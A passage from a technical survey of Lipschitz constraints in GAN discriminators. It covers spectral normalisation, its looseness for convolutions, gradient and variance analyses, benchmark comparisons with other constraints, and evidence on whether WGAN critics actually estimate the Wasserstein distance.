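Clipping and weight normalisation also bound each layer's spectral norm, but Miyato and colleagues argue that both methods shrink the layer's other singular values in doing so.

Weight normalisation rescales each row of the matrix to length 1. The squares of all the entries then add up to the number of rows, $d$, and this sum also equals the sum of the squared singular values:

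$$\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots=d.$$

The layer can stretch different directions by different amounts, but the squares of those amounts have a fixed sum. With 512 rows, it can stretch 512 directions by 1 each, or one direction by $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$ and the rest by 0. A discriminator benefits from being sensitive to its input, so training favours large stretches in a few directions. In the extreme case, every row is the same up to its sign, and all 512 units compute a single feature. Weight clipping pushes a critic towards the same extreme.

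Spectral normalisation fixes only the largest singular value of each weight matrix, at 1. The others can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and raising them does not lower the largest, so the discriminator can be sensitive to its input without using fewer features.

Miyato and colleagues plotted the squared singular values of the weight matrices in the trained discriminators that gave the best Inception Score under each method. In the first five layers, these values were concentrated in a few directions with weight clipping and weight normalisation, but spread more broadly with spectral normalisation. They argue that the early layers matter most because a signal that has passed through few ReLUs is still nearly linear in the input, so discarding features there leaves a crude discriminator.

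Orthonormal regularisation can go too far in the opposite direction. It penalises the distance between $W^{\mathsf T}W$ and the identity matrix, which pushes all the singular values to 1, although a discriminator may work better if it ignores some features. With spectral normalisation, the last convolutional layer used fewer than 100 directions. When Miyato and colleagues widened the layers on STL-10, mainly to enlarge the last one, image quality fell with orthonormal regularisation but not with spectral normalisation.

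The plots come from fully trained networks, so they can't show that the broader spread caused the better images. Spectral normalisation also doesn't require the singular values to be spread out, though it allows it. Fang and others (2021) later found that the gap between a layer's largest and smallest singular values can stay large under spectral normalisation, and attributed the remaining instability to this gap.

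### What the code does to a convolution

Most image discriminators consist mainly of convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position. A convolution is a linear map, so it has a spectral norm, but its full matrix is very large. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of a first layer with 64 filters of 7 by 7 on a 224 by 224 colour image, whose matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns.

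Miyato and colleagues avoid this matrix by reshaping the kernel into a smaller one, with one row per output channel and one column for each weight in a filter, and normalising that. The reshaped matrix describes what the layer does to a single patch of the image. Because the patches overlap, each input pixel affects several outputs, and the norm of the whole layer can be larger than that of the reshaped matrix.

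A kernel with one channel and nine weights of $\frac13$ shows the difference. Reshaping it gives a single row of length $\sqrt{9\times\frac19}=1$, so the code leaves the kernel unchanged. But on an image whose pixels all equal 1, every output away from the border is $9\times\frac13=3$, so the layer stretches the image by a factor of 3 there.

Tsuzuku and colleagues bounded the discrepancy. The true norm is at least the reshaped norm and at most $\sqrt n$ times it, where $n$ is the largest number of patches that share an input pixel. For a kernel of height $h$ and width $w$ that moves $s$ pixels at a time (the stride), on an input much larger than the kernel,

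$$n=\left\lceil\frac hs\right\rceil\left\lceil\frac ws\right\rceil.$$

The factor $\sqrt n$ is 3 for a 3 by 3 kernel with stride 1, and 2 for a 4 by 4 kernel with stride 2. It can be lower on small inputs, because fewer patches fit.

Miyato and colleagues' standard discriminator has four layers of the first type and three of the second, followed by a fully connected layer. The guaranteed bound on its Lipschitz constant is therefore $3^4\times2^3=648$, not 1. They acknowledge in a footnote that stride and padding change the norm, but only by a constant fixed in advance. That constant does no harm with a Wasserstein loss, but anyone who needs the actual bound has to include it.

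The factor is not only a worst case. Singla and Feizi computed exact norms for the layers of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained without spectral normalisation, treating every convolution as having stride 1. Three of its layers give an idea of the range:

| Kernel | Reshaped norm | True norm | Ratio | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7, 3 channels to 64 | 4.13 | 15.92 | 3.9 | 7 |
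| 3 by 3, 128 channels to 128 | 2.96 | 4.88 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 3 by 3, 512 channels to 512 | 2.75 | 7.48 | 2.7 | 3 |

Across the sixteen 3 by 3 layers, the ratio ran from 1.6 to 2.7.

Singla and Feizi proved that the true norm is at most $\sqrt{hw}$ times the smallest of four reshaped norms, one of which is Miyato and colleagues' version. Computing this bound for a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels took 0.033 seconds, compared with 1.04 and 15.7 seconds for two exact methods. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) replaces the four reshaped norms with the norm of the kernel as a four-dimensional array, which is never larger than any of them. The amount of computation is independent of image size for both bounds, and the paper extends the newer one to larger strides. Dividing a kernel by an upper bound like these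 guarantees a norm of at most 1, but usually leaves it well below 1.

Residual connections also loosen the bound. The Lipschitz constant of a sum can be as large as the sum of the constants, so a block that adds its output to its input can have a constant of 2 even if the layers inside have norm 1. Miyato and colleagues' residual discriminator for CIFAR-10 has four such blocks and then sums each feature over 64 positions, which can contribute another factor of $\sqrt{64}=8$. Even if every convolution were normalised by its exact norm, the bound would be $2^4\times8=128$.

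Applied papers often omit these details. For instance, *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026) states that dividing by the largest singular value ensures a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which is correct for a plain stack of fully connected layers with exact norms.

### A bound on the gradient of the weights

Spectral normalisation works well even though it does not enforce its intended Lipschitz constant. In *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020) looked for the explanation in the gradients of the score with respect to the discriminator's weights, which can explode or vanish even when the gradient with respect to the input is well behaved.

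Their first result is an upper bound. Take a discriminator with $L$ weight layers, ReLU between them, no biases and a raw output, and suppose that every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1. Then for any input $x$,

$$\|\nabla_{\theta}D(x)\|\le\sqrt L\,\|x\|,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the normalised weights. The proof has three steps:

1. On the way forward, no layer lengthens the signal, so the input to each layer has length at most $\|x\|$.
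2. On the way back, no layer lengthens the gradient, so the gradient that reaches each layer's output has length at most 1.
3. The gradient for one layer's weight matrix is the outer product of these two vectors, so its norm is at most $\|x\|$. Adding the squares over $L$ layers and taking the root gives $\sqrt L\,\|x\|$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between −1 and 1, so its Euclidean norm is at most 55.4. For an eight-layer discriminator, the bound is about 157, or a quarter of that if the discriminator ends in a sigmoid.

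A cap on the input slope alone gives no such bound. The two-layer network $D(x)=w_2w_1x$ with $w_1=1000$ and $w_2=0.001$ has a slope of 1, but its gradient with respect to $w_2$ is $1000x$. Spectral normalisation rules this out because it limits each layer separately. (The bound also matters for differential privacy, where the noise depends on the largest gradient one record can cause.)

The same reasoning supports giving every layer the same norm. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 4 and dividing another by 4 leaves the function unchanged. But for two layers, the bound on the total gradient is about $4.0\|x\|$ when the norms are 4 and ¼, compared with $1.4\|x\|$ when both are 1. Lin and colleagues proved that equal norms give the smallest gradient for discriminators in which each layer's gradient is inversely proportional to its spectral norm. Discriminators trained on MNIST, a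 dataset of handwritten digits, roughly fitted this assumption, as did those trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, apart from a slight deviation in the last layer.

The bound applies to the normalised weights, but the optimiser updates the raw ones, whose gradient carries the factor $1/\sigma(W)$. That gradient stays bounded if $\sigma(W)$ does not approach zero, and Lin and colleagues observed that $\sigma(W)$ usually grows during training. The bound also assumes that each layer's true norm is at most 1. The usual implementation only limits it to $\sqrt n$, which makes the bound much larger.

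In an MNIST experiment, some layers of an unnormalised discriminator had extremely large gradients throughout training. With a version of spectral normalisation that uses the true convolution norm, the gradients of all layers stayed within the bound.

### The variance of the weights

An upper bound does not stop gradients from vanishing. To address that problem, Lin and colleagues drew on a 1998 recommendation by LeCun and others to start a network with random weights of variance $1/n_{\text{in}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to each unit. A unit adds up $n_{\text{in}}$ terms, so if its inputs have variance 1, its output does too, and the signal neither grows nor fades from layer to layer.

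Lin and colleagues proved that spectral normalisation has nearly the same effect. For a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, whose entries are independent draws from one symmetric distribution with mean zero,

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{a_{ij}}{\sigma(A)}\right)\le\frac{1}{\max(m,n)}.$$

In the proof, symmetry makes the variance the same for every entry, so it equals the average squared entry divided by $\sigma(A)^2$. The squared entries add up to the sum of the squared singular values. There are at most $\min(m,n)$ nonzero singular values, none larger than $\sigma(A)$, so the variance is at most $\min(m,n)/(mn)=1/\max(m,n)$. For Gaussian entries they also proved a lower bound, which is smaller only by a constant and a factor of $\log\min(m,n)$.

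The reshaped kernel has one column for each weight in a filter, so it has $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, which is usually the larger dimension in hidden layers. In the CIFAR-10 layer with 256 filters, each filter has $128\times9=1152$ weights, so the weight variance is at most 1/1152, the value that LeCun's rule prescribes.

The theorem covers random matrices, so it applies to the start of training. In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with spectral normalisation, the variances stayed under the limit throughout training, which a good initialisation alone can't ensure. Without normalisation, the variances grew and the gradients soon collapsed. They trained with the hinge loss, which gives the discriminator no gradient for real samples that score above 1 or generated samples that score below −1. Large weights push the scores past these thresholds.

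### Why the strict version fails

The norm of the reshaped kernel only approximates the true norm of the convolution, but it worked better when Lin and colleagues trained a GAN on CIFAR-10. With the true norm, the gradients vanished and the Inception Score was comparatively poor.

The true norm is at least as large as the reshaped norm, and in their runs it was usually larger. Dividing by the true norm therefore makes each layer's output smaller, and the shrinkage compounds over eight layers. The variance theorem does not apply here because the full convolution matrix repeats the same weights many times and is mostly zeros, so its entries are not independent.

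To test whether the two versions differed only in scale, they multiplied all the normalised weights by a constant $s$ and trained with a range of values. The strict version's curve of Inception Score against $s$ looked like a shifted copy of the usual version's. At $s=1.75$, the strict version matched the unscaled usual version in Inception Score, gradient size and weight variance.

This is strong evidence that spectral normalisation does not work by holding the Lipschitz constant to 1. The strict version, with a bound of exactly 1, failed, whereas scaling each of the eight layers by 1.75 gives the discriminator a bound of $1.75^8\approx88$. The usual code avoids the problem because its approximation happens to loosen the constraint by about the right amount.

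### Scaled and bidirectional variants

Lin and colleagues used this analysis to design a better normalisation, which they call bidirectional scaled spectral normalisation (BSSN). It makes two changes.

The bidirectional part of BSSN follows Xavier initialisation, a 2010 successor to LeCun's rule. LeCun's variance of $1/n_{\text{in}}$ preserves signals in the forward pass, but preserving gradients in the backward pass requires $1/n_{\text{out}}$, where $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs that each input feeds. Xavier initialisation uses $2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ as a compromise. BSSN reshapes each kernel twice, once with a row per output channel and once with a row per input channel, and divides the kernel by the average of the two spectral norms. Lin and colleagues proved that the resulting variance is at most the Xavier value. Fully connected layers keep the ordinary normalisation.

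The scaled part multiplies the normalised weights by a constant, because the theorems give only the right order of magnitude. For instance, a random Gaussian matrix with 256 rows and 1,152 columns has a spectral norm of about $\sqrt{1152}+\sqrt{256}\approx50$ times the standard deviation of its entries. Dividing the entries by this norm gives them a variance of about 1/2500, less than half of LeCun's value.

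They trained each version with five random seeds, or three for the new versions on ImageNet. These are the average FIDs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA (faces) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 31.43 | 44.35 | 9.43 | 75.06 |
| Scaled only | 29.31 | 43.52 | 8.50 | 73.21 |
| Bidirectional only | 26.94 | 42.98 | 9.05 | 265.20 |
| Both (BSSN) | 26.94 | 42.90 | 9.05 | 69.04 |

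On CIFAR-10 the whole gain came from bidirectional normalisation, since the best scale was 1. On ImageNet, bidirectional normalisation without scaling failed completely, with the same vanishing gradients as the strict version, and adding the scale fixed this. On faces, scaling alone did best.

The advantage is less consistent when each method uses its best optimiser settings. Bidirectional normalisation still beat ordinary spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 (26.62 against 31.43) and on faces (8.54 against 9.09), but the two were nearly level on STL-10 (42.98 against 42.89). Image quality often fell late in training with ordinary spectral normalisation, while it mostly kept improving with the bidirectional version.

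Lin and colleagues stress that gradient control is probably not the only reason spectral normalisation works. They cite a separate suggestion by Miyato and colleagues that updates perpendicular to the current weights speed up training. Lin and colleagues' theorems also apply to any feed-forward network, so they don't explain why GANs seem to benefit more than other networks.

### Choosing the scale

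Miyato and colleagues presented the Lipschitz constant as the method's only setting and reported good results without tuning it. The table suggests that tuning still helps, but no theory yet predicts the best value. Kaiming initialisation multiplies LeCun-initialised weights by about 1.4 to suit ReLU-type activations, but Lin and colleagues found that such constants do not always work well for GANs. When they varied the scale of a LeCun-initialised discriminator on CIFAR-10, they found two good values, around 0.2 and 1.2, with worse results between them. Scaled spectral normalisation also had two good values, though different ones. They suspect that adversarial training causes this pattern but leave the question open.

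An alternative is to learn the scale during training, which Miyato and colleagues did by giving the normalised matrix a trainable multiplier. This gives up the bound of 1, so they controlled the slope with a gradient penalty. On CIFAR-10 with a standard convolutional network, adding the reparametrisation to WGAN-GP improved the FID from 40.1 to 32.0 and reduced the critic's overfitting to its training data. With a residual network, the FID improved only from 24.5 to 23.6. Lin and colleagues tested learned multipliers without a gradient penalty. Their results were better on faces but much worse on CIFAR-10, with an FID of about 42, and were very sensitive to the optimiser settings.

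Outside GANs, developers sometimes set the scale separately for each layer. *NN-Based FeFET Compact Modeling for SPICE Simulation* (2026) trains a small network to predict the current through a type of transistor. With plain spectral normalisation, the network could not reach the required output, so the model leaves the input layer unnormalised, keeps a norm of 1 in two hidden layers, and allows a norm of 2 in the third hidden layer and 4 in the output layer. After training, developers can fold the normalisation into the stored weights, so it adds no computation at run time.

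A scale is also needed partly because the layerwise bound is loose. In a small image classifier trained without any constraint, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the bound was about 40 times larger than the steepest slope they could find. The true gap may be smaller, because their search could have missed steeper places. If a normalised discriminator has a similar gap, a guaranteed constant of 1 would mean a real one of a few hundredths, and the generator's signal would be correspondingly weak. A larger scale compensates for this, but it raises the guaranteed bound by the same factor in every layer.

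## Stability, sample quality and cost compared

Two studies from 2018 trained GANs with many of these constraints on the same tasks. Their scores are now outdated. The best FID on CIFAR-10 in the earlier study was above 20, and R3GAN has since reached 1.96. But the two studies still cover more constraints side by side than newer comparisons do, and they strongly influenced current default settings.

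### Six optimiser settings

Miyato and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with seven other ways of constraining the discriminator. They tested on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a more varied set of photographs at 48 by 48 pixels. All the methods used the same convolutional architecture and trained for 100,000 generator updates. Weight clipping and all the other methods except WGAN-GP used the standard GAN loss.

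Each method ran with six settings of the Adam optimiser. Three came from earlier papers and used learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.0002. The other three used a rate of 0.001 to test the methods under more aggressive training. WGAN-GP failed to train a good generator at any of those three settings on either dataset, while spectral normalisation was much less sensitive to the settings. Miyato and colleagues attribute WGAN-GP's failure to where its penalty acts. The penalty applies at sampled points that depend on the generator's current output, so the points move quickly when the learning rate is high. Spectral normalisation acts on the weights and does not depend on the samples.

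These are the scores at each method's best setting:

| Method | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, STL-10 | FID, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty, Wasserstein loss | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Gradient penalty, standard loss | 6.93 | 37.7 | – | – |
| Batch normalisation | 6.27 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Layer normalisation | 7.19 | 33.9 | 7.61 | 75.6 |
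| Weight normalisation | 6.84 | 34.7 | 7.16 | 73.4 |
| Orthonormal regularisation | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |

Spectral normalisation and orthonormal regularisation tied on CIFAR-10, but orthonormal regularisation did better on STL-10, even after both had trained for twice as long (FID 44.2 against 47.5). Spectral normalisation did better on harder tasks. With a residual network, its FID was 21.7 against 23.8 for orthonormal regularisation on CIFAR-10, and 40.1 against 42.4 on STL-10. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, GANs with no normalisation or with layer normalisation collapsed early in training. Orthonormal regularisation stopped improving after about 20,000 iterations, while spectral normalisation kept improving.

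Comparing methods by their best scores can hide fragility, because a method that works at only one of the six settings can score as well as one that works at all of them. The test also fixed the penalty weight at 10 and the clipping limit at 0.01, which a developer would normally tune, and the researchers were testing their own method.

Spectral normalisation also took less computing time. On STL-10 it worked best with one discriminator step per generator step, so a run with twice as many generator updates still finished before WGAN-GP's original run.

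### A search over hundreds of settings

The second study, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018), came from Google researchers who had not invented any of the main methods it compared. It covered the WGAN-GP penalty, spectral, batch and layer normalisation, a penalty on large weights, and DRAGAN, which penalises the gradient close to real images. The main tests used images of faces and bedrooms at 128 by 128 pixels, a residual network and the $-\log D$ generator loss. The study then repeated the comparison of the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation using other losses and a second architecture.

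The study began with 24 settings from the literature, training each from five random starts and keeping the median FID. It then tried 240 more, half with one discriminator step per generator step and half with five. An optimiser chose these in rounds of ten, using the scores so far. The study compared methods by the best 5% of runs and by the FID a developer could expect after trying a given number of settings.

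Both the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation outperformed an unconstrained discriminator, but neither made training fully stable. Batch normalisation in the discriminator made the results worse. Spectral normalisation consistently improved the images, while the gradient penalty helped only in some cases and after an extensive search for the right balance between penalty and loss. In one comparison, it took at least six settings to get an FID below 100 with the gradient penalty, while two were enough to do better with spectral normalisation. These results held for both the Wasserstein and least-squares losses and for both architectures.

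Kurach and colleagues therefore recommended the $-\log D$ loss with spectral normalisation as the default for a new dataset, and suggested that developers with more computing power could add the gradient penalty and train to convergence. Combining the two clearly beat the baseline. They attribute this partly to the way spectral normalisation treats convolutions, which leaves the discriminator's Lipschitz constant above 1, so the penalty still has an effect.

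The ranking partly reflects how the study set its training budget. Every run on the larger images got 100,000 discriminator steps, so a model taking five of these per generator step made only 20,000 generator updates. A separate test in the study found that another 100,000 steps would probably improve the models with a gradient penalty. The ranking is therefore better evidence of the quality a developer gets for a fixed amount of computation than of the best quality each method can reach. The study also left the R1 and R2 penalties to future work.

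Comparing FIDs across papers can be misleading because researchers compute the score differently. Some use training images as the reference and others use test images, and the number of generated samples ranges from 5,000 to 50,000. These choices can change the result by more than 10%.

### Comparisons since 2025

The comparison by Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues separates the loss from the constraint. Their loss, BOLT, is the WGAN gap between real and generated scores, computed after a sigmoid has squashed each score to between 0 and 1. They trained it against WGAN-GP with the same network, optimiser and gradient penalty for 20 passes through the data. They also trained a GAN with the hinge loss and spectral normalisation. These are the FIDs:

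| Dataset | WGAN-GP | BOLT with the same penalty | Hinge loss with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 46.9 |
| Churches | 43.5 | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| Bedrooms | 102.5 | 28.4 | 28.8 |
| Faces | 10.3 | 9.2 | 19.6 |

Without any constraint, the BOLT loss failed on faces and bedrooms, as it had on CIFAR-10, with FIDs above 300 and above 400. Training worked only with a constraint, and the Wasserstein loss performed worst on three of the four datasets. The sigmoid complicates the comparison because it shrinks the loss relative to the penalty, so $\lambda=10$ is effectively a stronger penalty for BOLT than for WGAN-GP. Most of the figures also come from single runs.

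On CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP still had a much worse FID after 100 passes, at 68.5 against 34.9 for BOLT and 35.8 for the hinge loss. Its recall, which measures how much of the real data's variety the generator covers, fell from 0.183 after 20 passes to 0.102 after 100. The FIDs were much closer on STL-10, at 49.7 for WGAN-GP, 44.8 for BOLT and 46.9 for the hinge loss.

In a toy test of mode collapse with data in 25 small clusters, WGAN-GP and BOLT both covered all 25 in each of three runs, while an unconstrained standard GAN covered six on average.

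### Does the critic measure the Wasserstein distance?

Arjovsky and colleagues gave the usual explanation for these gains. A well-trained critic's loss estimates the Wasserstein distance up to a constant factor, so the generator has a smooth quantity to reduce. If that is right, critics that satisfy the Lipschitz bound more closely should estimate the distance better and train better generators.

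One can check the bound with the c-transform, a tool from optimal transport. For a critic $f$ and a generated sample $y$, it is

$$f^c(y)=\min_x\big(\|x-y\|-f(x)\big),$$

where $x$ ranges over the real samples in the batch. The critic's usual gap is the average of $f(x)$ over real samples plus the average of $-f(y)$ over generated ones. Replacing $-f(y)$ with $f^c(y)$ gives a second version of the gap, and this one can never exceed the batch's transport cost, however steep $f$ is. If the second version comes out smaller than the first, some real sample scores too far above some generated one for the distance between them.

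*Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) builds a training method called CoWGAN on this check. At each step, the method compares the two versions. If the c-transform version is smaller, the critic trains on it, which lowers the score of the real sample that failed the check. A corresponding check raises the scores of generated samples that fail it. When neither check fails, the critic trains on the ordinary gap. The method has no penalty, so it has no $\lambda$.

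Experiments compared CoWGAN with WGAN-GP, with $\lambda$ at 1 and 10, and with an earlier method that always trains on the c-transform version. On two fixed sets of points in the plane, CoWGAN's critic had a slope of about 1 almost everywhere, and its gap matched the true distance. The other methods' critics had neither property. With batches of eight points, those methods still struggled after 10,000 steps. On 5,000 handwritten 1s and 5,000 handwritten 2s, only CoWGAN's estimates converged to the true distance.

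Kwon and colleagues also measured critics' slopes while training image generators. They drew 64 real and 64 generated images and took the largest ratio of score difference to distance, which would be exactly 1 for the best critic. CoWGAN stayed close to 1, and WGAN-GP fell short of it. The WGAN-GP critic could still be steep locally, because a function can be steep in places and still change little between distant images. These tests did not include clipping or spectral normalisation.

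CoWGAN produced images that looked about as good as WGAN-GP's and ran six times faster. Most of the speedup must come from needing fewer critic steps, because when both methods took one critic step per generator step, 100 generator updates took 4.2 seconds with CoWGAN and 5 seconds with WGAN-GP. Kwon and colleagues instead credit the speedup mainly to avoiding gradient computations.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, trained a WGAN-GP critic for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. This is an easier task than GAN training, where the generator's output keeps changing. The exact Wasserstein distance between the sets, computed by linear programming, was 41.21. The gap between the critic's mean scores on the two sets, divided by its steepest measured slope, was about a tenth of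 that. Changing $\lambda$, the batch size, the learning rate or the architecture did not fix this.

The shortfall implies that the critic's score rises, on average, at no more than about a tenth of its steepest slope between generated and real images. The gap is the average rise in score from a generated image to a real one, and random pairs of such images are at least 41.21 apart on average, because the optimal plan minimises the average distance. The penalty pushes the gradient's norm towards 1 but does not constrain its direction, so much of the critic's slope may point somewhere other than towards the real data.

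A weakness of this experiment is that both sets contain real photographs. If they are random samples from the same collection, the distance between them comes entirely from the finite sample size, and a critic could detect it only by memorising individual images. A critic that generalised well would correctly estimate a distance near zero. A second experiment avoids this problem by using eight clusters of points in the plane, where 1,000 samples are enough to measure the distance accurately. At the end of training, the true distance was still 6.92 times the critic's normalised loss.

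### Why a better estimate gives worse images

The c-transform lets researchers test the other half of the explanation, that a more accurate distance makes a better generator. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, found that the c-transform estimates the distance more accurately than the alternatives but does not give the best generator. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the test on faces with a network based on StyleGAN. The c-transform produced blurry faces although it matched the distance between batches very closely, while WGAN-GP produced realistic ones with a poor estimate. WGAN-GP's loss also did not fall as its faces improved, although Arjovsky and colleagues had found that a clipped critic's loss tracked image quality.

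Part of the trouble is that training compares only small batches. Suppose the data are the numbers 0, 1 and 5, all equally likely, and each batch holds one real and one generated number. A perfect generator also outputs 0, 1 and 5 with equal probability, and the average distance between its number and the real one is $20/9\approx2.2$. For a generator that always outputs 1, the average distance is only $5/3\approx1.7$. Minimising the batch distance therefore favours the generator that has collapsed to the median, and Kwon and colleagues prove that this happens for any such one-dimensional dataset.

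Stanczuk and colleagues found that a batch of real faces is, on average, further in estimated Wasserstein distance from another batch of real faces than from a batch of one average face repeated. Larger batches barely help, because in $d$ dimensions the error in the estimated distance shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ samples. At $d=20$, roughly the effective dimension some researchers estimate for CIFAR-10, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples.

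Stanczuk and colleagues then tried to remove the batch problem by using a smoothed version of the distance that needs far fewer samples. In one experiment they computed it directly, without a critic. The faces were still blurry and lacked variety. They conclude that the Wasserstein distance itself is at fault, because it compares images pixel by pixel. By that measure, a slightly altered photograph can be further from the original than a photograph of something else. Their conclusion remains a conjecture, since heavy smoothing turns the distance into something other than the Wasserstein distance.

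A real critic avoids some of this because it can only compute the functions its network allows. *Some Theoretical Insights into Wasserstein GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and Tanielian, 2021) studies critics that obey the 1-Lipschitz bound exactly. Even these measure only the largest gap that any critic of the same architecture can produce, which is never larger than the Wasserstein distance. The paper shows that the smaller the network, the faster this quantity converges as the number of samples grows. A limited critic therefore estimates the Wasserstein distance poorly, but the quantity it does measure can be learned from a realistic amount of data.

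### Usable gradients whatever the loss

A rival explanation is that the constraint helps by giving the generator usable gradients, and the Wasserstein distance has little to do with it. Much of the evidence above fits this explanation. In Miyato and colleagues' table, the gradient penalty worked better with the standard loss than with the Wasserstein loss. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained a standard GAN and a WGAN with discriminators built to be exactly 1-Lipschitz. Both improved, although there is no theoretical reason for a standard GAN to need the bound. They tested this only on clusters of points, and their evidence is a set of scatter plots.

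They also raise the possibility that WGAN-GP came with well-chosen settings. They cite a 2017 study that tried 100 random settings for each of seven GAN losses and found that a well-tuned standard GAN could match WGAN-GP. That study used only one, fairly small architecture. Kurach and colleagues, four of whom had worked on that study, suggest that constraints matter more in deeper networks, so good tuning probably can't replace them there.

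Zhou and colleagues offer a theory of why a Lipschitz constraint would help with almost any loss. Without one, the optimal discriminator's score at a point depends only on the densities of real and generated data at that point. If no real data lie nearby, the gradient there contains no information about where the real data are. This differs from a vanishing gradient because the gradient can be large and still point in a useless direction. In their toy experiments with an unconstrained least-squares GAN, the gradients pointed in almost random directions.

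Suppose the discriminator's loss includes a penalty proportional to the square of its Lipschitz constant, $k$. At the optimum, the score of a generated sample $x$ cannot go any lower without increasing $k$, because some real sample $y$ already scores higher by exactly $k\|y-x\|$, the most the constant allows. The gradient at $x$ then points straight at $y$, by the same reasoning that gives WGAN-GP its target slope. This holds for any loss that always rewards higher scores for real samples and lower scores for generated ones, under mild conditions on its shape.

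An example from Zhou and colleagues shows that a critic can measure the Wasserstein distance exactly and still be useless for training. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality requires the critic to be 1-Lipschitz everywhere, but they prove that a weaker condition gives the same distance: a real sample's score may exceed a generated sample's by at most the distance between them. If the real and generated samples lie on parallel lines a distance 1 apart, a critic that scores 1 on the real line and 0 on the generated line satisfies this condition and gives the correct distance. But the condition leaves the critic's scores between the lines undefined, so the generator gets no direction to move in.

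CoWGAN enforces only this weaker condition, and Kwon and colleagues give their own proof that it is enough to compute the distance. The condition does not guarantee that the critic's slope will be near 1, but in two dimensions it still was, presumably because a neural network fills in the space between samples smoothly.

Scores can also drift during training with the Wasserstein loss, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. The other losses that Zhou and colleagues' theory covers fix the level of the scores. Their experiments compared six losses, each with the same kind of penalty and a separately tuned $\lambda$. All five others beat the Wasserstein loss on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with FIDs of 14.90 to 15.75 against 16.47 on Tiny ImageNet.

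The theory describes the best possible discriminator, and trained ones may be far from it. Zhou and colleagues checked gradient directions on real images with only ten CIFAR-10 photographs and ten fixed noise images, because finding the best discriminator for a full dataset is not feasible. Stanczuk and colleagues' critic was still far from optimal after 300,000 steps. However, Korotin and colleagues found that many methods approximate the ideal gradient reasonably well even when they get the distance wrong, which makes the theory somewhat more relevant to trained discriminators. The constraint explains the gains better than the Wasserstein distance does, since changing the loss under a fixed constraint often improved the images, while removing the constraint ruined them.

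### The methods side by side

The costs below are relative to an unconstrained discriminator step, and the failures are the ones that researchers reported most clearly in experiments.

| Method | What it bounds | Where | Hard or soft | Main settings | Extra cost per step | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | Each weight, and through it the slope, very loosely | Every input | Hard | Clipping limit $c$ | Almost none | Exploding or vanishing gradients; critics that are too simple |
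| One-centred gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | Gradient norm, pulled towards 1 | Random points between real and generated samples | Soft | $\lambda$; critic steps per generator step | Roughly doubles it | Breaks down at high learning rates |
| One-sided gradient penalty (WGAN-LP) | Gradient norm, only above 1 | The same points | Soft | The same | Roughly doubles it | Lower quality when $\lambda$ is very large |
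| R1 and R2 | Average squared gradient norm | Real samples (R1), generated samples (R2) | Soft | $\gamma$, often changed during training | Also needs a second backpropagation; less if computed only on some batches | With R1 alone, gradients can explode on generated samples |
| Spectral normalisation | Largest stretch of each layer | Every input | Hard, but above 1 for convolutions | Scale, often left at 1 | 10–20% on small images, almost none on larger ones | Vanishing gradients if the bound is exact; quality can fall late in training |
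| CoWGAN | Score difference relative to distance | Pairs of real and generated samples in a batch | Soft | None for the constraint | Distances between all pairs in the batch | Nothing constrains the slope away from the samples |

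## Whether a constrained discriminator still memorises

Lipschitz constraints limit the discriminator's slope, which gives the generator usable gradients. A constrained discriminator can still memorise training images, because it sees the same finite set repeatedly.

### Remembering which points were real

A generator with continuous random input has zero probability of producing any given image exactly, so its samples and the training images are disjoint with probability 1, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) proves. This holds even if the generator matches the data distribution perfectly. The ideal discriminator would then score every image ½, but a flexible one can do better on the finite samples it trains on by scoring 1 on every training image and 0 on every generated one. Because both sets come from the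 same distribution, it can only separate them by memorising which images were real.

Their proof that a network can do this (at least well enough to keep a fixed margin between the two sets) builds a lookup table:

1. Rescale every sample, real or generated, to length 1.
2. Give the network one hidden unit per sample, whose weights are that sample multiplied by a large constant. A unit responds most strongly when the input equals its own sample.
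3. Apply a softmax, which turns the responses into shares that add up to 1. Nearly the whole share goes to the matching unit.
4. Set each unit's output weight above ½ if its sample is real and below ½ if it is generated.

For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 50,000 generated ones, this takes about 307 million weights. Thanh-Tung and colleagues note that a deep network could do this with far fewer.

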